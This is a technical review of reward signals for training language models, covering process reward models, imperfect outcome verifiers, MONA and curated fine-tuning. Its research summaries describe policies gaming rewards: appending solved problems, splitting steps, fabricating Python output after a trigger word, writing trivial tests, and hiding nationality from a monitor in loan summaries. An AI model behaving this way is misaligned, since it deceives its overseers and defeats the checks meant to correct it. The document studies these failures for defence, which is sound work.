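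The paper's summary reports a fall in reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but these figures don't compare outcome feedback with process feedback. Both are trace errors, so they cover only solutions with right answers. The 14.0% comes from Google's PaLM-540B, an earlier and larger model given only a few examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from a policy that imitated human solutions and then trained against an *outcome* reward model. The policy trained against the PRM scored 3.8%, a difference well within the noise. Raters read 200 solutions per system, and the 3.4% could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether an error counts when one rater reports it or only when both do.

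The better evidence for process feedback is the drop from 12.4% to 4.4% when a policy is trained by imitation instead of reinforcement of right answers, with the same selection method. But a policy trained against an outcome reward model reached 5.5% with no step labels and only five worked solutions in its prompt. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of this kind of reward model matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels, which record whether the final answer was right, only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model learns to check steps because recognising a correct step is simpler for it than working out the answer internally.

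This shortcut may work only in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. An assistant may earn higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users, and a model trained to predict those ratings would then learn to favour manipulation. Uesato and colleagues therefore expect outcome feedback to produce worse reasoning in other fields than it did in mathematics.

Sound reasoning also made abstention more effective. When the policy trained by imitation skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores, its final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on the rest. The same rule cut the error only threefold for the policy trained on right answers alone.

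The PRM also beat an outcome reward model, by 78.2% to 72.4%, in the best-of-N test by Lightman and colleagues, which measures how well a reward model selects solutions, not how well it works for training. But the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model's dataset was ten times as large, and the PRM's consisted mostly of wrong solutions.

Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used their large PRM to label one set of solutions, then trained one small reward model on the step labels, a second on whether the large PRM accepted the whole solution, and a third on whether the final answer was right. The model trained on step labels was best at choosing among solutions at every dataset size. The second model clearly beat the third, although both received one label per solution. The researchers attribute this gap to solutions that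 reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the large PRM rejects and the answer check accepts. False positives from a verifier that checks only final answers can therefore make a reward model worse even when the only goal is more right answers.

The PRM's advantage also held on recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. With 100 solutions per question to choose from, the PRM picked a correct one for 72.9% of questions, the outcome model for 63.8% and majority voting for 61.3%. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, says it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics. If they do extend, OpenAI writes, process supervision could be both more capable and better aligned than outcome supervision.

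### Training without reference answers

The human annotators in both studies could see the right answers. A harder test is to train a PRM and then a policy without an answer key.

*ScalePRM*, originally called SPARK, uses repeated checking instead of an answer key. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote determined each step's label. The team then trained a generative PRM on written checks that agreed with the vote on every step.

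The PRM trained on majority votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. A third PRM, trained on checks by a model that could see the right answer, scored 66.4. The team's explanation for the small lead over the third PRM is that a checker that knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and to fail sound steps when it doesn't. The team also labelled 788 steps by hand, and the majority vote matched those labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

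For reinforcement learning, the PRM generated a rationale and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. A rollout received a reward of 1 if the final verdict was favourable and the response had the right format, and 0 otherwise. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on ground-truth answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one more correct solution raises the score on either by 3.3 points. But the gap between the two training methods remains when scores are averaged over 16 attempts per problem, with 45.2% for the PRM reward and 41.4% for ground-truth answers.

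Rewards from a PRM trained without an answer key produced a better policy than rewards from the key itself. The experiment doesn't show why. The PRM may have withheld reward from answers that were right by luck, or it may have accepted right answers that the automatic comparison rejected because of their format. The written rationales seem essential, since a PRM that gave step verdicts without them brought the policy to only 44.1%, about the same as the answer key did.

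The 47.4% result also used a single reward per rollout. The PRM checked the steps, but every token received the same advantage, as it would with an answer checker. The team tried several ways of using the step verdicts in the update itself. The best one cancelled the update for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones. This raised average accuracy on three of the benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%.

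Without restrictions, the policies found ways to raise these rewards that had nothing to do with solving problems:

- *Appending a solved problem.* After failing at the assigned problem, the policy added an unrelated one that it could solve. The PRM judged the addition and gave full marks. Rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The team stopped this by requiring exactly one answer and no text after it.
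- *Splitting steps.* One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. If a solution has two wrong steps out of ten, that share is 0.8, and ten trivial additions raise it to 0.9. During training, the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39.
- *Merging steps.* Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, so the policy learned to pack the whole solution into one.

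The team penalized step counts to discourage merging steps and splitting them, which also happened under its best method. The reward with the 40% weight performed worst. These fixes target the exploits seen in these runs, and a different policy could find others.

Majority voting worked well for labelling steps but badly as a direct reward. When the team rewarded the policy for agreeing with its own most common answer, accuracy at first kept pace with ground-truth training, but it collapsed after 150 training steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

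Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found another problem when they trained a 3-billion-parameter policy using only scores from GenPRM, the critique-writing PRM by Zhao and colleagues, as the reward. The reward was the harmonic mean of the lowest step score and a score for the complete solution, so it was low if either score was low (0.9 and 0.2 give 0.33, for example). Accuracy rose, then dropped suddenly while the reward kept rising. The policy had stopped putting its final answer in the box that the answer checker looks for, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect missing boxes rather than worse mathematics.

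PRISM adds a second reward, self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's predictions for the next token are from treating all tokens as equally likely. The total advantage is

A = A(PRM) + γ × A(self-certainty)

where γ sets the weight of self-certainty. On its own, self-certainty is a poor reward because it makes the policy more confident whether or not it is right. In one long run, the policy began adding unrelated questions to its responses to show more confidence. But self-certainty also taught the policy to follow the required format, which the PRM's scores did not. The following table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after training with each reward:

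| Policy | Before training | Ground-truth answers | Self-certainty alone | PRM alone | PRM and self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 57.8% | 67.2% | 12.4% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, harder training problems | 61.4% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 73.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so for the larger policy the combined reward performs about as well as ground-truth answers. On the easier GSM8K, the same policy scored 84.3% with the combined reward and 67.9% with ground-truth answers. Such a large gap on grade-school problems suggests that formatting accounts for part of it. Ghimire and colleagues also warn that the quality of its PRM limits the method. If the PRM misses a type of error, the policy may learn to make it.

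### Long solutions and whole proofs

Reasoning models often write pages of trial and error before they answer. A PRM that scores every line of this text has to follow abandoned attempts, and it may penalise mistakes that the model later corrected. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by first using a language model to reduce the text to the steps on which the answer depends. Its verifier, the Outcome-based Process Verifier, then looks for the first wrong step in the summary.

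Summaries are also easier for people to check, and experts labelled more than 40,000 of them. In each round, the researchers ran the current verifier several times on every solution and sent the experts mainly the solutions where its verdicts disagreed. On a held-out set of 2,200 solutions, the finished verifier scored an F1 of 83.1 for deciding whether a solution contains an error, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 76.3. When the finished verifier also had to name the exact step, it scored 74.7.

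Wu and colleagues used the verifier to audit a public training set whose solutions had all passed an answer check. It flagged 53,700 of 674,000 mathematical solutions, or 8.0%. Experts read 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed that 44 (88%) were flawed. At that rate, an estimated 7.0% of the set is flawed, not counting any errors the verifier missed. In 19 of the 50, the solution altered the problem or assumed a condition not stated in it. Two of the six false alarms occurred because a poor summary left a gap in a correct argument.

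The verifier also improved selection among attempts. A 32-billion-parameter policy solved about 55% of the problems from a 2025 competition in a single attempt. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised this to 66.6%, and weighting the vote by the verifier's judgments raised it to 73.3%. For the weighted vote, the verifier checked each attempt 64 times, or 4,096 checks per problem. Wu and colleagues did not use the verifier as a reward for training a policy, so their evidence supports only filtering and selection.

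In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a verifier that reads the reasoning. Without a reference solution, the verifier lists the faults in a complete proof and gives it one grade: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. It isn't strictly a PRM because it grades whole proofs, but it has to examine the steps to find the faults.

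To train the verifier, mathematicians graded a set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its grade came to theirs:

reward = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

The verifier could still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the fault lists, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate.

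The policy had to write a proof and then assess it in the same format as the verifier. Its reward was

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment

where the second score is high only if the policy's own grade is accurate and the faults it lists are real. A policy that writes a worthless proof can thus earn 0.24 by describing the faults accurately, but it earns nothing by calling the proof perfect. A policy does best if it finds and repairs the faults before it finishes.

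As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues eventually replaced the human graders with many independent runs of the verifier. A proof received the lowest grade any run gave it if enough runs gave that grade and the meta-verifier confirmed their objections. If no run produced a valid objection, the proof received a 1. This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training.

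The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier's judgment. The system used heavy computation, with a pool of 64 proofs per problem, 64 checks of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues compared it with other companies' models but not with the same base model trained on final answers, so it is hard to tell how much the verifier contributed. Still, final-answer rewards could not have trained the policy on these proof problems.

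### Judging actions by foresight

Some supporters of process feedback worry more about what a capable system might do to obtain a good result than about faulty reasoning. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by the research organisation Ought, argues that in the short term, process feedback lets developers apply machine learning where they have no access to outcomes, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, it argues, process feedback helps to avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game their outcome measures.

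Ought (2022) gives the example of an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser trains on the financial returns from its decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, so it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to help assess them.

Uesato and colleagues explain that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction can earn more reward by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, the assistant may still influence their preferences, but the reward for an action does not increase when that action later makes users more satisfied. A developer could keep the outcome reward and penalise manipulation, but this works only for manipulation that the developer can detect.

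Google DeepMind researchers have turned this argument into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose each action to maximise different quantities:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this action + expected rewards for all later actions
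- MONA: reward for this action + approval of this action

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans, but only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. It has no incentive to use an early action to set up a later reward that the overseer did not foresee.

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code that follows earns 0.6 under thorough tests and 1.0 under trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, which gives 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the tests only on their own reward, which is 0.9 either way,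 so it does not favour trivial ones. In the actual runs, the model learned to write easily satisfied tests under ordinary training, and it earned high rewards but did badly on separate high-quality tests. It wrote better code when trained with MONA, despite earning lower rewards.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It called a Welsh teacher's finances sound but treated the same figures with suspicion when the teacher was English. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on performance. The monitor probably did not cause the concealment, because the ordinarily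 trained model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, but an agent trained with MONA did not.

In all three experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning used the same step-level rewards as MONA. Scoring the steps is therefore not enough to prevent a hack that spans several of them. The common method of summing a PRM's scores from each step onward also credits each action with the rewards that follow, so the agent can still gain reward by setting up a later hack.

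The source of the approval also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with a measured result. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its success determined the approval. The model again made hidden use of nationality, because the summaries could steer the frozen copy too. The researchers therefore rule out approval that depends on observed consequences, including Monte Carlo step labels of the kind introduced in *Math-Shepherd*. A PRM trained on such labels offers little of the protection that Ought and Farquhar's team want from process feedback.

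Even with independent approval, MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a model trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

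How much this reduces performance depends on how the overseer decides which actions to approve. The most cautious overseer approves only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. A less strict one approves actions that seem likely to help the agent, which allows plans that the overseer could not carry out. An overseer who waits to see the actual result loses no performance, but then MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

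The evidence for MONA comes from small experiments, and the two with language models had only two steps per episode. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for systems at the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare, disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

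## The case for repairing the outcome verifier

Many developers would rather keep an outcome verifier that is sometimes wrong than replace it with a PRM, whose learned score is also sometimes wrong. An answer checker or test suite measures the result they want, though imperfectly, while a PRM's score is only a proxy for it. When a checker rejects a right answer, an engineer can read its code, find the cause and fix it. A PRM is a neural network, so nobody can list its mistakes in advance, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding them. On this view, developers should repair the verifier faults that do real damage and tolerate the others.

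### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

DeepSeek made the best-known version of this argument in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the model that popularised RLVR. The company tried a PRM during development and dropped it for three reasons:

- *Steps are hard to define.* A solution in algebra divides naturally into lines, but general reasoning has no such unit.
- *Steps are hard to judge.* Labels from models may be too poor, and human labelling does not scale.
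- *A learned judge gets hacked.* DeepSeek considers this inevitable once a PRM supplies the reward. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek instead used simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format equally. Trained with these rewards alone, an early version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, to 77.9%.

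DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general helpfulness, where it had no rules to apply. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it found that training against them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This supports the third reason, although these models scored whole responses rather than steps. The risk of reward hacking therefore also applies to an outcome verifier that is a learned judge.

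DeepSeek published no measurements to support its three reasons. It granted that PRMs rank finished responses well and can help guide a search, but argued that these advantages did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training. The first two reasons are somewhat weaker than they were in January 2025, because critique-writing PRMs and general models have become much better at judging steps. Later that year, DeepSeek trained a policy with a learned verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, but for proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. Its case against PRMs is strongest where answers can be checked reliably.

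### How much random error training tolerates

Training can absorb a good deal of verifier error if the error is random. Rad and colleagues consider a prompt that the policy answers wrongly with probability p. Leaving aside the limits that GRPO places on each update, they derive how p changes on average during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. As long as the policy gives both right and wrong answers, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of training. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative, while training has no direction if J is zero. Rad and colleagues describe this as "rate, not fate" because, when J is positive, its size only changes how long wrong answers take to die out.

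The delay can still be long. Late in training, if the verifier never rejects a right answer, p falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. If the verifier sometimes does, p falls only in proportion to 1/t, and halving the remaining errors requires doubling the total training time instead of multiplying it by 1.4.

The table shows what this implies for two of the verifiers in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, using their error rates on MATH-500. Its last two rows assume that the errors are random and that a quarter of the rollouts are correct.

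| | Rule-based checker | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0% | 33.6% |
| False negatives | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | 0% | 55% |
| Advantage gap between right and wrong answers, relative to a perfect verifier | 93% | 44% |

More than half of the answers the judge rewards are wrong, but its J is well above zero, so the theory predicts that both verifiers eventually lead to the same accuracy. Late in training, a policy trained with the judge would give about 2.2 times as many wrong answers as one trained with the rule-based checker for the same time. This prediction fails if the policy can learn to trigger the judge's false positives. The checker accepted no wrong answers in this test, so the policy had no false positives to exploit.

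Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially flipped rewards. Within their training budget, however, noise also lowered the model's final score. Gupta and Joshi report that it scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

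*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a similar test on grade-school mathematics with even smaller models. Sampling more rollouts per prompt did not close the accuracy gap caused by noise, and false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. The two studies differ on which kind of random error is worse, but in both, noise lowered accuracy and training did not recover the loss.

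The effect of reward noise also depends on the model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped rewards on 30%, although J was still 0.4.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) measured how much verifier noise training can tolerate, using short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. Each group of rollouts had a set probability, the noise rate, of having all its test results reversed. An 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.49 before training reached 0.890 with correct rewards. Its score stayed within one point of 0.890 at every noise rate tested up to 20% and fell two points at 30%, but was much worse from 40% upwards. The validation set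 had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of almost three points.

Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) × A. At q = 0.2, that is 60% of the clean signal and still has the right sign, which is why this kind of noise does so little harm. Reversing the rewards of single rollouts does more harm because it scrambles the ranking within a group. The best score was 0.900 without noise. At a noise rate of 10%, it was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with single rollouts reversed.

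These experiments resampled the noise each time a prompt came up, so later rounds could undo the effect of an earlier mistake. But a real test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. In a more realistic experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge model that predicted their results. The policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising.

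A good judge doesn't have to be expensive, however. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using a judge that checked each response against a weighted list of criteria. Three expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the trained policies. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. Across all the tasks, policies trained with Gemma scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge for each task. An even cheaper selection rule cut grading costs by 99.7% instead of 98.8%, but the average gap grew to 2.7 points and reached 6.2 points on one medical evaluation.

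A judge's agreement with the expensive models only roughly predicted how well it would work in training. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had agreement F1 scores of about 0.76, but training with Gemma produced one of the better policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than before. Training with the weakest judge tested also left the smallest policy well below its starting point. The researchers did not test whether policies could exploit the judges' biases, so their results support using cheap judges only where exploitation is unlikely or someone checks for it.

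### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

This tolerance for verifier errors disappears when a policy can earn reward by causing them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where a program can check every answer correctly. They added one fault at a time to the verifier. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 20%.

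| Fault in the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% |

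J cannot explain the last row because this verifier's errors are systematic rather than random, since a word triggers them. The verifier never rejects a right answer, so its J is one minus the false-positive rate and can't fall below zero. For random errors, the theory would predict slow learning or, at worst, none.

The policy learned to do more than insert "python" into its usual solutions. It wrote something that looked like a Python program, made up the output, and gave the made-up number as its answer. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then mostly solved the problem correctly.

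Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the clean advantage was +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. A trigger that appears in one right and one wrong response therefore has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, and one that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58. Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Triggers with a positive one usually led to a plateau, because the policy got the reward for the trigger and stopped improving.

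Frequency mattered because the policy has to produce a trigger before training can reinforce it. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses, and rewarding it brought the true reward down to 0.02. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% and disappeared during training, and the true reward ended at 0.89.

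A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse policy. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain margin of the right one, accuracy stalled. The researchers then made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy did worse, apparently because the rewards pushed the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

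These faults were artificial and unusually consistent. When the verifier rewarded "python" only half the time, the policy did not exploit the fault. But real verifiers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a judge favored stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into "Thought Process:". Other real faults did no such damage. Leaky tests for a set of Python problems raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other tests unchanged. Developers therefore need to know which errors their policy can learn to exploit before they decide what to repair.

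### Rechecking rejected answers

Rule-based answer checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers, so the easiest repair is to recheck the answers they reject. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses to mathematics problems that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models both labelled 38.5% of these rejections as mistakes, and the researchers found only one labelling error when they read 200 of those cases themselves.

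Such mistakes can leave the policy with no learning signal from a prompt. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the prompts, while the language models found none for only 35%. For about 15% of the prompts, the checker had failed to recognise any of the right answers. Rechecking does not help when every rollout really is wrong, and some developers use step scores only for those prompts.

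TinyV accepts every answer that the rule-based checker accepts and sends the rest to a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also combined rules with a model, which added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

A second checker can also do harm by accepting wrong answers that the first one rightly rejected. Suppose the rule-based checker in the earlier comparison passes its rejections to the judge model, and the two err independently. The false-negative rate falls from 10.4% to 0.104 × 0.162, or 1.7%, but the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 33.6%, so J falls from 0.90 to 0.65.

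For J to rise, the second model would have to accept fewer than 8.7% of wrong answers. If the rule-based checker rejected half of all right answers, as some such checkers do on general-science questions, the limit would be about 42%. Rechecking therefore helps most where the rules perform worst. Nobody has reported TinyV's false-positive rate, so it is unclear how exploitable it is.

A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed test does not necessarily produce a much better policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained verifier xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify but improved the policy by only 0.8 points. In another experiment, a policy learned to exploit a judge fine-tuned to check answers, and after about 450 steps the judge's rewards no longer tracked the true ones.

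### Correcting the update for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the training signal and leave the verifier alone. Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two such adjustments in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The *backward* correction produces a reward that is right on average. For a verifier with random errors, this reward is

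corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The corrected reward is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for an acceptance and −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14, for a rejection. On average, right answers receive 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and wrong answers receive 0. Because the correction divides by J, it amplifies the remaining noise when J is small.

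The *forward* correction instead reweights the terms of the update so that its average direction matches the one error-free rewards would give. It needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small verifier.

GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which cancels any fixed shift or scaling, so both corrections have to come after this step. With format-dependent false negatives added on purpose, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues regard the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, which would explain why it helps most when noise has slowed training.

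Neither method can identify which answers the verifier got wrong. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit.

### Hardening and combining judges

To harden a judge, developers search for inputs that fool it and train it to reject them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs against an unhardened judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on words and symbols that had fooled it. This cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search found other inputs that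 fooled the hardened judges 9 to 31% of the time, so developers would have to repeat the process, much as DeepSeek feared for PRMs.

Another approach is to combine several weak verifiers. Weaver, a 2025 method from researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, merges the scores of many judges and reward models to choose among sampled answers. It gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers. It estimates each verifier's accuracy largely from the pattern of agreement among them, so it needs few labelled answers.

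Combining verifiers works best when they make different mistakes. If nine independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time. Real judges share many errors, and one study found that nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes. One method that accounts for shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither team used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

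Developers may also have a trusted check that takes too many resources to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated such a check with the faulty verifier. Running the trusted check every ten steps was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required running it every second step. In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger in nearly every response. The faulty verifier then gave no training signal, so the policy learned only from the trusted steps.

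Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models. So there is much less evidence that these repairs work than that training tolerates random noise.

### Repairing labels and tests

A checker cannot make up for incorrect reference answers. In the study that took its incorrect references from the model's own mistakes, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were incorrect and by 9.8 points when all were. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

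Repairing test suites can take less work than their error rates suggest, because a few bad suites cause many of the errors. For one set of Python problems, researchers could predict where weak tests would reward wrong code by sampling 16 programs per task before training. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false positives. In a separate project, an automatic loop that ran its repairs before accepting them fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. That check matters because most of the tests that a language model wrote for Rajan's audit rejected the reference fix.

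The same approach works for graders of AI agents. In one set of environments, closing loopholes in the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at the tasks. But an audit covers only what someone thought to examine, and a stronger policy may find loopholes that a weaker one missed.

### Formal proofs

In some parts of mathematics, developers can replace the judge with a proof checker such as Lean. The policy writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof checker therefore checks the reasoning as well as the result, without using a learned model.

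The main remaining risk is a wrong formal statement. For example, a problem might concern whole numbers between 2 and 10, while its formal version covers numbers smaller than 2 and larger than 10. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is trivially true, and a policy can earn full reward with a valid but worthless proof. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 errors, 398 of them confirmed by machine. These errors included statements that were trivially true in this way, loopholes in the surrounding software and statements that nobody could prove.

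Translating answers into formal statements introduces errors too. One system that translated answers automatically and then tried to prove them was right in 84.5% of the cases it accepted. Even so, formal checks can be useful in training. When researchers rewarded a model for matching its own majority answer, but only if Lean could confirm that answer, the model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when they used the true answers.

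### Where repair runs out

Repairing a verifier requires an independent way to tell right from wrong. For an essay or an open-ended medical question, a developer can improve the judge but may still be using the wrong criteria. In one medical study, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the policy had not met. A strong judge did not have this problem, but the list of criteria still left out something that mattered, since models that judged the responses without the list preferred those of the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts.

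When problems have definite answers but no answer key, a few reliable labels can help a lot. In one experiment, labeling 20% of the problems kept a policy trained on its own majority answers from collapsing, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully rather than at random. DeepSeek had no reliable check for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human-written demonstrations and only brief reinforcement learning.

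Repairing the answer checker also does not help if the goal includes sound reasoning. Even a perfect checker would have rewarded all the correct competition answers in the study by Guo and colleagues, although only about half rested on sound reasoning. Outside formal mathematics, detecting the unsound reasoning requires a learned model that evaluates the steps, and DeepSeek's objections to PRMs apply to that model too.

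## The case for curated supervised fine-tuning

The argument for curated supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that developers who cannot trust any available reward should collect examples of good work and train the policy to imitate them, instead of optimising a reward. A lawyer who could not write down rules for scoring contracts can still draft a good one and judge a colleague's draft. Each example has to be right only once, whereas a reward has to stay accurate over millions of outputs from a policy that keeps changing.

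### How curated fine-tuning works

Each training example consists of a prompt and a complete response. Training makes every token of the response more likely, given the text before it, by minimising

loss = −Σ_t log π(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where π is the policy and y_t is token t of the response. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats this as a special case of reinforcement learning in which every example in the dataset has a reward of +1 and nothing has a negative reward. This makes training stable. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so the objective has an upper limit, but an update that pushes a rejected response down can go on lowering its log-probability forever and ruin the model.

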